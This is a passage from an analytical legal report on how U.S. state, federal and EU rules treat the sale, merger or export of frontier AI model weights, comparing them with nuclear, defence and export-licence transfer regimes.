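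The retailer has the better argument. Courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, and it would be odd to create a new class of regulated companies in a paragraph about fines. The uncertainty might still persuade a cautious buyer to contact the office before running the model. The fine would hardly deter a large company, because a full year of it comes to $365,000. Even if the state won, the retailer would only have to file a statement or pay the fine. It wouldn't owe a safety framework or incident reports, which the Act requires only of frontier developers.

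### What the renewed statement would contain

The lab has to renew its own statement when ownership of the model passes to the retailer, but the Act doesn't say within how many days. Because the daily fine applies to a company without a "current" statement, it is safest to file on the day of the sale. A lab that fails to renew might also face much larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, since these cover failure to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires.

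The office might learn nothing from the renewed statement. The lab must give its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and selling a model changes none of these. It need not list its models, so it could comply by refiling the same information with a new date. If the chatbot was the lab's only frontier model and the lab has left the business, it may not have to file at all, because only a company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model needs a current statement.

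The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, has the power to fix much of this. Under section 1428(2) the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add questions about which models a company has sold, to whom, and whether it kept a copy. Section 1429 also authorises DIGIT to adopt regulations and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use regulations to explain what "operate" means and who must file after a sale. It probably couldn't classify the retailer as a frontier developer, because an agency can interpret a statutory definition but generally can't replace it.

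The accounts of the law published in November 2026 mention no draft regulations. The National Law Review cites departmental guidance, but it concerns the quarterly summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The state has also said little about enforcement. Infobae reported that a spokeswoman confirmed the state could act against companies that fail to register but gave no details. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

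### Ownership lists and the 12 percent holder

The disclosure statement is more informative about changes in the lab's owners than about changes in its models. The thresholds, 5 percent for private developers and 50 percent for publicly traded ones, apply to shares a person "beneficially" owns, according to Public.Law's copy of the current *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These include shares registered in someone else's name if the person enjoys their benefits.

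A private lab must name an investment fund that owns 12 percent of it. If the lab then lists its shares on a stock exchange and the fund keeps its 12 percent, the fund may have much the same influence over the lab, but the lab's next statement will not name it. The statement will also omit a founder with 40 percent. Most listed companies have no holder with half the shares, so most would file an empty list.

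A private company must also name anyone who held 5 percent or more of it, or of its predecessors, during the previous five years. If the fund sells its stake while the lab is still private, the lab must list it as a former owner for up to five years. The lab doesn't have to name the fund if the sale comes after the stock market listing. After a merger, the requirement to cover predecessors can reveal who used to own a company that no longer exists.

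Federal securities law partly fills the gap for listed companies. It requires investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their holdings publicly, so New York officials could look up the fund in the federal filings. But they would have to know to look, and this wouldn't help with a developer listed only on a foreign exchange with looser rules.

The Act leaves a separate gap for private companies, because it requires a list of names but not the size of each stake. If the fund raises its holding from 12 to 45 percent, it may gain effective control of the lab without changing the list. The statement must be renewed if its information has "materially" changed, but it is doubtful whether it has in this case. DIGIT could solve this by adding a percentage column to its form.

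The rules also overlap for a lab that belongs to a listed group. The lab itself is closely held, which suggests the 5 percent threshold, but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which suggests the 50 percent threshold. The Act has no rule for choosing between them. Someone who owns 12 percent of the parent arguably has a 12 percent beneficial interest in the lab too, and would appear under the 5 percent threshold but not under the 50 percent one.

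### Other American laws and the EU

New York's 2025 text is the only American law or bill compared here that is known to have had a general successor clause.

| Law or bill | Who is responsible | Does a buyer that has trained nothing take over the duties? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | A company that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing | Yes, if it gets all the intellectual property rights and the seller keeps none | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 |
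| RAISE Act, 2026 text | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Probably not, though the penalty on "any person" leaves some doubt | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | The same as New York's 2026 text | Apparently not; the definitions have no successor clause | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; summaries describe duties similar to California's | Unclear; the summaries mention no rule on buyers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
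| FRONTIER Act | A company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | No, but an emergency order can bind a buyer | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name | Probably, if it relaunches the model under its own name | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |

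California and New York define a frontier developer in the same words, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. But California's law, SB 53, doesn't require a disclosure statement, so there is none to renew after a sale and no penalty on "any person". The retailer's position is therefore clearer in California than in New York, but California is less likely to learn of the sale.

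If Illinois's definition of a developer also depends on training, the independent audits that The Paypers describes would cover the lab that sold the model, not the retailer that runs it.

In the EU, Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Suppose the retailer relaunched the chatbot in Europe under its own brand. It would be the provider if buying a finished model counts as having one developed. Regulators would probably say it does, because EU product law has long treated a company that sells someone else's product under its own brand as the manufacturer. If the retailer kept the lab's brand, the lab would find it harder to argue that it was no longer the provider, because it first put the model on the market.

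The AI Act has a more explicit rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on such a system after someone else has marketed it becomes the new provider. The original provider no longer has that role but must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information. New York's 2025 clause lacked this handover duty. Article 25 doesn't apply to general-purpose models themselves, so it covers a sale of weights only if the model is part of a high-risk system.

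A company that modifies a model can also become responsible for it after using less computing power in Europe than in New York. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. In New York, the company would need to use more than 10^26 operations itself.

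### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would apply nationwide and largely displace the state laws. Like the New York and California laws, it defines a frontier developer by whether the company "has trained" a model, but its size test is different. A developer is "large" if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Officials would apply this test on the first day of each month, so a growing buyer would move into the higher category sooner than in New York. The bill counts training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation as AI development spending but does not settle whether the price of a finished model counts.

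Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of those that had filed. The contents of the statement are almost the same as in New York, including the 5 and 50 percent ownership lists, so here too a lab could renew after a sale without naming the buyer. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives is tidier in several respects, however:

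- A developer would have to renew its statement every year, and no later than the date on which it transferred ownership of a frontier model.
- The daily penalty would be $10,000, ten times New York's.
- The penalty would apply to "a large frontier developer", not to "any person", so the retailer clearly wouldn't have to register.

The bill does bind buyers in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a developer's work on a model, or its deployment or internal use of the model, presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order the developer to stop or restrict that activity. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates, "successors and assigns", and would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model. An assign is someone who receives property or rights, so a retailer that bought the chatbot while an order was in force would probably have to obey it.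 Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations could lead to prison. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

The power is much weaker if the sale comes first. In the example, the lab sells the chatbot in March and the danger becomes apparent in May. The Secretary can restrict only "a frontier developer's" activities, and the retailer isn't a frontier developer. Commerce could try serving the order on the lab and treating the retailer as its assign. But it would first have to find that the lab's activities presented the risk, and by then the lab would no longer be running the model.

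States might not be able to fill this gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, says this provision targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. For this purpose alone, the bill defines a developer much more broadly, as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model. The retailer owns the chatbot, so the bill would protect it from such state obligations as a developer without requiring it to register with federal officials or report incidents to them.

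The retailer might lose that protection if it were "solely a deployer" of the model, because the bill excludes such companies from the broader definition. The bill doesn't define "deployer". A company that only runs a model for its customers seems to be one, but a company that also owns the weights can argue that it is not solely a deployer. If that argument succeeded, New York could not require the retailer to report the deaths in May, and federal law would not require it either.

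## Mergers, share sales and asset sales

Most companies that want a frontier model will also want the people who built it, so they will try to buy the whole lab rather than the model alone. Lawyers can structure the purchase as a merger, a share sale or an asset sale. They usually choose based on tax and debt, but the choice also determines whether the weights legally change hands.

### What happens to the weights in each deal

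Suppose a phone maker buys an AI lab's shares to get its chatbot. The two sides sign a contract, wait for any approvals they need and close the deal on an agreed day. Nothing happens to the weights that day. The same engineers have access to them, and the lab's contract with its cloud provider continues.

After the takeover, the phone maker can appoint a new board, which can tell the lab's staff to copy the weights to the phone maker's data centres or give more employees access to them. If the lab only shares copies with its parent, it keeps title to the weights, so a rule triggered only by a change of title would cover neither the takeover nor the copying.

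If a phone maker buys an AI lab's model in an asset sale, the contract has to list what it is buying, such as the weights, the code that runs them and the records of safety tests. At closing, the lab signs over title and sends the weights. From that day, they are in a new place, guarded by people who may never have handled them before. The phone maker may also need a new cloud provider, because the lab may not be able to transfer its cloud contract without the provider's consent.

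A title rule covers an asset sale. It should also cover a merger in which the phone maker absorbs the lab, although the parties could dispute this if the rule mentioned only "sales".

In many deals that companies call mergers, the buyer of a lab sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the lab and disappears. The lab survives as the buyer's subsidiary, and its old shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer. Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger, and buyers like it because they don't need every shareholder to agree to sell. The lab owns the weights throughout. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that such a merger did not breach a ban on assigning a contract "by operation of law or otherwise", because the company that held the contract had survived. If the buyer instead merged the lab into the subsidiary, title to the weights would pass to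 the subsidiary. The engineers, the servers and the ultimate owner could be the same in both versions, but a rule that defines a transfer as a change of title would cover only the second.

A company can also reorganise without an outside buyer. It might put a new holding company above the lab, which leaves title to the weights where it was, or assign the weights to a sister company that owns all the group's intellectual property, which transfers title.

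A company can also hire a lab's staff and license its models without buying the lab. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the AI lab Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its shareholders and its title to the models. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger, then cleared it. A rule based on title would not apply to a deal like this, and a rule based on control of the lab probably wouldn't either, because the buyer gets no power over the lab. But if the buyer gets a copy of the weights, theft becomes more likely, especially since the lab has just lost most of the people who knew how to protect the original.

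| Deal | What happens to the weights | Does a title-only rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale | The lab keeps them under a new owner | No |
| Merger in which the lab survives | The lab keeps them under a new owner | No |
| Merger in which the lab disappears | The surviving company owns them automatically | Yes |
| Asset sale | The buyer gets title and a copy | Yes |
| New holding company above the lab | The lab keeps them | No |
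| Assignment to a sister company | Title moves within the group, though the file may not | Yes |
| Licence plus hiring of staff | The buyer may get a copy, and the lab keeps title | No |

A title-only rule would not cover four of the seven deals. New York's duty to renew a disclosure statement would apply to some of these four, but only when the deal materially changes other information on the form, such as the list of owners.

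### Nuclear plants: consent before control changes

Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear plants in 1954. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act bars anyone from transferring a nuclear licence "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The word "indirectly" covers share sales, in which the buyer gains control of the licence although the company still holds it. The section has no exemption for mergers or for changes within a corporate group.

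*Transfer of licenses*, the NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an application to transfer an operating licence to describe the new holder's identity and its technical and financial qualifications in as much detail as a first application would. The application must also explain the deal and include an agreement to limit access to Restricted Data, a legal category of secret nuclear information. The NRC approves the transfer if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful. In an indirect transfer the licensed company stays the same, so the NRC checks whether the deal would affect that company's qualifications, according to a notice about an Arizona plant (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

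Neither section 184 nor the rule sets a deadline for the decision. When the power company Vistra acquired Energy Harbor, which had four reactors in Pennsylvania and Ohio, the review took 167 days. The companies applied on 14 April 2023, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a notice on 22 May inviting comments and requests for a hearing. It received none and approved the deal on 28 September, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of Vistra Operations Company LLC; Energy Harbor Nuclear Corp* (2023). At least five business days before closing, the companies had to send the names, addresses and citizenship of the directors and principal officers of four new companies in the ownership chain. Vistra also had to prove that the plants would have enough insurance. The approval would lapse if the companies didn't close within a year, unless the NRC extended it.

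The same order covered Comanche Peak, a Texas plant that Vistra already controlled. For business and tax reasons, Vistra was placing three new subsidiaries between itself and the company that owned the plant. The NRC treated this as an indirect transfer, although Vistra remained the ultimate parent. An AI rule with the same wording would apply when a lab adds a holding company, which a rule based on title would not cover.

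The requirement can also apply to ownership changes several levels above the licensed company. El Paso Electric owns 15.8 percent of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, and is licensed to possess its share but not to operate the plant. An investment fund indirectly owns El Paso Electric, and the fund is managed by its general partner, a company with three individual members who each hold about a third. When one member was retiring and another person was to replace him, El Paso Electric had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for consent. It applied on 28 January 2026 and got approval 97 days later, on 5 May, according to the commission's *In the Matter of Arizona Public Service Company; El Paso Electric Company* (2026). The public had 20 days to request a hearing and 30 days to comment, and nobody did either. The plant's operator stayed the same, and the application proposed no physical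 or operational changes.

Copying this rule for AI would produce many unimportant applications. A lab might need government consent because one partner in an investment firm had replaced another, even if neither had ever had access to the lab's servers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can cope because it has few licensees. According to its *Reactor License Transfers*, it has reviewed more than 115 transfer applications since it approved the sale of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999.

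Consent can fit into the timetable of a very large deal. The utilities NextEra and Dominion announced a merger worth about $67 billion on 18 May 2026 and expected to close it within 12 to 18 months, according to Nuclear News' *NextEra, Dominion to merge in major utilities announcement* (2026). By 1 September, the NRC was reviewing the indirect transfer of licences for four Dominion plants, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC weighs indirect transfer of licenses in NextEra, Dominion proposed merger* (2026). Even a review as long as Vistra's would finish well before the expected closing date. The utilities would have to wait anyway for approval from other regulators and their shareholders.

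The content of the review is less suited to AI. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *License Transfers & Mergers*, officials mainly check that the licensee can pay to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. Plant staff, procedures and policies typically aren't part of a transfer. This is reasonable for a reactor, which stays at the same site when its owner changes, but a new owner could move weights to another building within hours. An AI authority would need to ask where the buyer plans to keep copies, who will have access to them and whether the lab's security team is staying.

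The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also used a lighter test for less dangerous material. Its *Regarding Transfer of Control of a Corporation Holding NRC Licensees* concerned a corporation with two subsidiaries licensed to handle source material, such as natural uranium. The corporation could change hands without approval if the licensees kept their names and the people doing the day-to-day work didn't substantially change. This guidance is older and may no longer apply, but the condition about staff would work well for AI labs. A share sale could need only a notice if the lab kept its security team and servers, but would need a review if they were replaced.

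### Defence companies: notice within five days

The rule for defence companies is much lighter. An American company that makes or exports military items, even once, must register with the State Department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters* describes registration as primarily a way to tell the government who makes and exports these items. Registration doesn't give anyone the right to export.

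A registered company must give written notice within five days of a change in its name, address, legal structure, ownership, control, directors or senior officers. It must also report setting up, buying or selling a subsidiary that makes or exports defence items. A share sale to an American buyer would therefore require notice, but the parties wouldn't have to wait for an answer. If the buyer is foreign, the company must notify the department at least 60 days before the sale.

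After a merger, the new company must also list its old and new names, the registration numbers it will keep, and every export licence it still wants to use for goods it hasn't yet shipped. Any licence it leaves out becomes invalid. It must amend its approved agreements with foreign partners to show the new name and submit signed copies within 60 days, unless it gets an extension. An AI authority could similarly require a merged company to list every model it had taken over and every place it kept a copy, and cancel the permit for any model it left out. Officials couldn't easily compile that list themselves, and the risk of losing a permit would give the company a good reason to be thorough.

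These notices take little work. In 2024 the State Department expected to receive 698 of them and estimated that each would take two hours, according to the Federal Register. The department uses them to keep its own register accurate, decide what to do about existing licences and consider any effects on national security.

The defence rule has a gap where New York's ownership clause is strongest. Its five-day list covers changes to companies, not sales of individual products or designs. If a missile maker sold the plans for one missile to another American company, without selling a subsidiary or division, it wouldn't have to send a notice. It would only have to keep a record of the sale, in most cases for at least five years, and show it to officials on request.

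### Export licences: the permission doesn't follow the goods

An export licence lets a company send particular items to particular recipients abroad. The holder can't transfer its licence without prior written approval from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under section 750.10 of the bureau's export rules. BIS will approve only one transfer of the same licence, and the new holder must be subject to American jurisdiction.

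The current holder must give the reasons for the transfer, say whether anyone is paying for it, and name the legal document that created the new company or moved the assets. The new holder must accept full responsibility for controlling the exports. If it is taking over all or most of the business, it must also certify that the deal legally obliges it to fulfil the old holder's duties. Section 750.10 sets no deadline for BIS to decide, and the old holder normally keeps the licence until it does. If BIS refuses, the old holder can still use the licence only if it remains legally and practically able to meet its responsibilities, which a lab that had ceased to exist in a merger could not do.

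BIS will approve a name change on a licence only if the company's ownership and legal status haven't changed since the licence was issued. After a merger or acquisition, the licence holder should submit a new application. This applies to recipients as well as exporters, so if a lab has a licence to send weights to a foreign customer and a rival buys that customer, the lab should apply again. The two provisions are hard to reconcile when the exporter itself merges, because one allows the licence to be transferred and the other calls for a new one.

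These rules treat owning an item separately from having a licence to export it. A phone maker that absorbed a lab would own the lab's weights as soon as the merger took effect and could run them domestically, but it couldn't use the lab's export licences until BIS agreed. A licensing regime for frontier models could similarly let ownership pass on the day of the merger but bar the buyer from running the model until the authority had approved the buyer's security. The merger could go ahead on time, though a buyer might hesitate to pay for a model it couldn't yet use.

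### Premerger review

Large American deals already face one general review, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing, according to the law firm Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. Meanwhile, officials consider whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. If they have doubts, they can demand more documents, which extends the wait, and they can sue to stop the deal.

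The duty to report a deal starts at a transaction size of $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million, for deals that close on or after 17 February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *HSR Size-of-Transaction Threshold to Increase to $133.9 Million*. Between that figure and $535.5 million, the parties must report only if one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter.

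Premerger review does not test how well either company protects model weights. Officials might consider the weights as a commercial asset, for example if a purchase would give one company the only two good models for some task, but the risk of theft isn't a competition question. Foreign investment screening can consider security, but it is a separate process. Premerger review affects custody only indirectly. The buyer can't take control of the lab during the waiting period, so the lab should keep charge of the weights until that period ends.

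The size thresholds are also a poor guide to danger. A struggling lab might sell a two-year-old frontier model for $90 million, below the threshold, and the model could be just as useful for making a biological weapon as when it was new. The Act generally exempts reorganisations within one group. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as an acquisition, so a deal to license a model and hire its developers may need no filing. When companies do file, the law keeps the documents confidential, so an AI authority couldn't count on seeing them and would have to require its own notice if it wanted to know about the deal.

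### Three AI deals

OpenAI's restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, was largely an internal reorganisation. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

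Under a test based on who appoints the board, control of OpenAI's models didn't change. Under the 25 percent threshold in Dean Ball's draft statute, both the Foundation and Microsoft would have counted as controlling the company. A rule like the nuclear one would probably have required consent, since the NRC required it for the smaller change at Comanche Peak. It's hard to say whether a title rule would have applied, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published which company in the group owned the weights before and after.

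The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, did review the plan. They secured commitments that included a role for the nonprofit's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. They could do this because a charity controlled the business, and they wouldn't have the same power over an ordinary lab.

The clearest public statement about weights in this deal is the joint announcement that OpenAI and Microsoft made on the day of the restructuring. The companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and listed model weights among the things Microsoft kept rights to. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models from its own cloud, so it has copies in its data centres. The announcement didn't give the number of copies or describe how either company protected them.

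SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, combined with his AI company xAI in February 2026. Reports at the time said xAI would become a SpaceX subsidiary. If that's right, xAI kept title to the weights of its Grok models, and a title rule would not have applied. If SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, or later does, title passes to SpaceX, perhaps without any change on the servers. Whether a control rule would have applied to the original deal depends on whether the rule defines control by the immediate parent company or by the person at the top, because xAI's parent changed but Musk already led both businesses.

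SpaceX is presumably registered with the State Department, because rockets can count as defence items. If it issued new shares to xAI's investors, the change in its ownership may have required a five-day notice. That notice would have covered SpaceX's ownership, and the defence rule would not have required SpaceX to mention Grok's weights. There seems to be no public account of whether any copies of the weights moved after the deal or whether SpaceX's staff gained access to them.

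Nvidia, the chip maker, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share models. Outside developers made most of the models on the site. The public models are of little concern here because anyone can already download them, but customers also store private models there. If Nvidia buys Hugging Face's shares, customers will still own their models and Hugging Face will still have the files, but Nvidia will control the company responsible for keeping them secure.

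A customer with a private model on the site isn't a party to this deal and may learn of it only from the news. New York's ownership clause wouldn't apply to the customer's model, because title to the model doesn't change. Premerger review covers a multibillion-dollar purchase like this one, but not the security of customers' files. The nuclear rule comes closest, because El Paso Electric also had only a right to possess, and the NRC still required consent when control changed far up its chain of ownership. Nvidia and Hugging Face don't appear to have explained publicly who at Nvidia will have access to the private models. A transfer rule that applied only to developers wouldn't cover this case, so lawmakers would also have to require companies that store frontier weights for others to report changes in their own ownership.

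## Foreign buyers and exports of weights

If a foreign company buys an AI lab, two more sets of American rules may apply. Export controls limit who can receive the weights, and investment screening can stop a foreign buyer from taking over the company that holds them. In January 2025 the government created an export control for frontier weights, which would also have required many foreign buyers to report a purchase in advance. It withdrew the control four months later, before companies had to comply.

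### What counts as an export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. To "release" technology or source code means to let a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or to pass it on in speech or writing. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or a release abroad to a citizen of a third country. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country.

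| Event | Term in the export rules |
|---|---|
| An American employee in Paris downloads the weights from California | Export to France |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa opens the file in California | Deemed export to India, if weights count as technology |
| The lab's French subsidiary copies the file to Singapore | Reexport to Singapore |
| A company in Singapore sells its copy to another company there | In-country transfer |
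| The lab stores an encrypted backup in Ireland and keeps the only key | None, if the encryption is good enough |
| The lab sells a copy to an American company for use at home | None |
| A customer in Brazil asks the chatbot a question | Ordinarily none, because the weights stay on the server |
| A foreign company buys the lab's shares | None |

The definition of an export has no exemption for companies in the same group. A lab that copies its weights to a French subsidiary's server has exported them, even if nobody outside the group can log in. However, storing unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if it is encrypted end to end to a federal standard and isn't deliberately kept in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The subsidiary has to decrypt the weights to run the model, though, and it would then need the same permission as for an ordinary export.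 Anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing this will cause an unauthorised release, also needs permission.

The foreign engineer in California is a harder case. Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and it isn't obvious which category weights are closest to. The 2025 control treated them as technology. Without that control, a lawyer could argue that weights are closer to object code, because nobody can learn how a model works by reading the numbers. If the rule applies, the export is treated as going to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer with an American green card isn't a foreign person, so the rule doesn't apply.

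Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items that aren't on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive goods and technology, fall into a residual class called EAR99. They can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, restricted companies or weapons programmes. The rules don't cover technology and software that BIS defines as "published", meaning that anyone can obtain them and pass them on freely.

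### Buying the company instead of the file

Suppose a Japanese phone maker buys all the shares of an American lab whose weights are on servers in Virginia. The phone maker now controls the model, but the purchase isn't an export because the lab is still an American company. The lab exports the weights only if it later sends a copy abroad or gives the file to one of its new owner's foreign engineers.

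The export rules already deal with this problem for satellites. A satellite in orbit can pass to a foreign owner without crossing a border, so BIS also counts a transfer of a spacecraft's "registration, control, or ownership" as an export. This can apply to a buyer from any foreign country if the spacecraft services or assembles other spacecraft, but for other kinds it applies only to buyers from the arms-embargoed countries. The clause covers only spacecraft, but the government could write a similar one for frontier weights, since a model's owner can also profit from the model wherever the file is.

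### Classification 4E091

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. According to Perkins Coie, the entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The most advanced models at the time had used about half that much computing, so the entry didn't affect any existing model.

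Published weights were exempt, and they also affected which closed models were controlled. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as a threshold that floats upwards. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American rule by publishing a strong model. This is reasonable, since a foreign buyer could have downloaded that model anyway.

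A company could also have trained a published model further and kept the result secret. The new model was covered only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the new total. For a published model trained with 10^26 operations, the second condition was stricter and required more than about 3.3 × 10^25 extra operations. A quarter of the new total equals a third of the original training, which is the European Commission's threshold for a modified model.

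BIS (2025) required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of covered weights, to any country. An exception allowed unlicensed exports to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The recipient could not be in an arms-embargoed country and had to store the weights in a facility that met detailed security conditions. Everyone else faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse a licence unless there was a good reason to approve it.

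The conditions applied to the site that would hold the new copy, which New York's disclosure statement does not cover. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used, in server rooms without windows. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection, with tighter rules for any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months. For the 200-gigabyte model in the first section, a steady leak of about 13 kilobytes per second would be fast enough to do that.

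The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A Japanese lab that trained a closed frontier model on such chips would have needed an American licence, or the exception, to send the weights to Australia. A sale of those weights between two companies in Tokyo would have counted as an in-country transfer.

### When a new parent changes the rules for a copy

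Because 4E091 depended partly on a company's ultimate parent, an acquisition could have changed a holder's legal position even if nobody copied or moved the weights. Suppose a French company had a subsidiary in Singapore that ran an American lab's model. Singapore wasn't one of the 18 partners, but the subsidiary qualified for the exception through its French parent. If a Malaysian group bought the subsidiary, the exception would no longer apply. The lab would need a licence to send the subsidiary the next version of the model, and probably wouldn't get one.

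The subsidiary could probably have kept the copy it already had, because an in-country transfer requires a new user or a new use, and after a share sale the subsidiary is still the user. If the Malaysian group moved the copy to another of its companies in Singapore, the user would change and that company would need a licence, even though the group would control the model in both cases.

The rule was inconsistent about companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in different countries. BIS offered the exception to companies with either one in a favoured country, but applied the presumption of denial to companies with either one elsewhere. A German company with a Saudi parent met both conditions. Read literally, the rule let it receive the weights without a licence, but officials would probably have refused it a licence if it had applied for one.

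The rule also listed warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. One was a customer asking for help to train a covered model when the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries. The cloud provider was then supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished weights. It would have had to ask this of a lab whose new owner was outside those countries.

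### The withdrawal of May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. The department said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with the many countries outside the favoured group, and it promised a replacement.

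No general control on exporting weights seems to have replaced 4E091 by December 2026. On the day of the withdrawal, the department warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips for training models if they knew the models were for weapons or military intelligence in countries such as China. That guidance did not cover the sale of a finished model. Officials can still restrict foreign access to particular models, as the June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models shows.

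An American lab can therefore probably sell its weights to an ordinary company in France or the United Arab Emirates without an export licence, but it would need one to sell to many buyers that the government has listed by name.

### The 50 percent rule for affiliates

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain items. For many of these organisations, the restriction covers everything subject to the export rules, including items that aren't on the Commerce Control List. It can therefore apply to frontier weights even without 4E091, unless the weights are published.

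These restrictions traditionally did not cover a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary was a separate company and not itself listed. The department changed this with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule automatically extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List, a separate list of military users, or certain sanctions lists. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together.

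Suppose a German company runs an American lab's model under licence, and an investor on the Entity List owns 30 percent of the company. If a second listed investor buys 20 percent, the two together own 50 percent and the company becomes a restricted recipient. If the investors' restrictions covered weights, the lab would then need an export licence to send the company an updated model. The company could probably keep its existing copy where it is, as in the Singapore example, because the user would be the same.

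The lab might still have some influence over that copy if the model needed a software key that expired. When a customer becomes restricted, BIS applies the new licence requirement to later software keys as well as later software. If weights count as software for this purpose, the lab would need a licence to renew the key, and without one the copy would stop working. A customer able to modify the program might bypass the key, so it would be a weaker safeguard than keeping the weights on the lab's own servers.

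The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains two limits of the rule that matter for acquisitions. The rule depends on ownership, not control, so it would not automatically cover a company in which a listed investor held 45 percent of the shares and appointed most of the board. It also covers only foreign companies. If a listed Chinese company bought half of an American lab, the rule would not restrict the lab, and the government would have to rely on investment screening.

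The rule was in force for about six weeks. The department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). After the truce was extended, the department extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, through 10 January 2027, without repealing or revising the rule. Unless the department acts again, the restrictions will return in January, and exporters that check only buyers' names will miss the companies they cover.

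### American screening of foreign purchases

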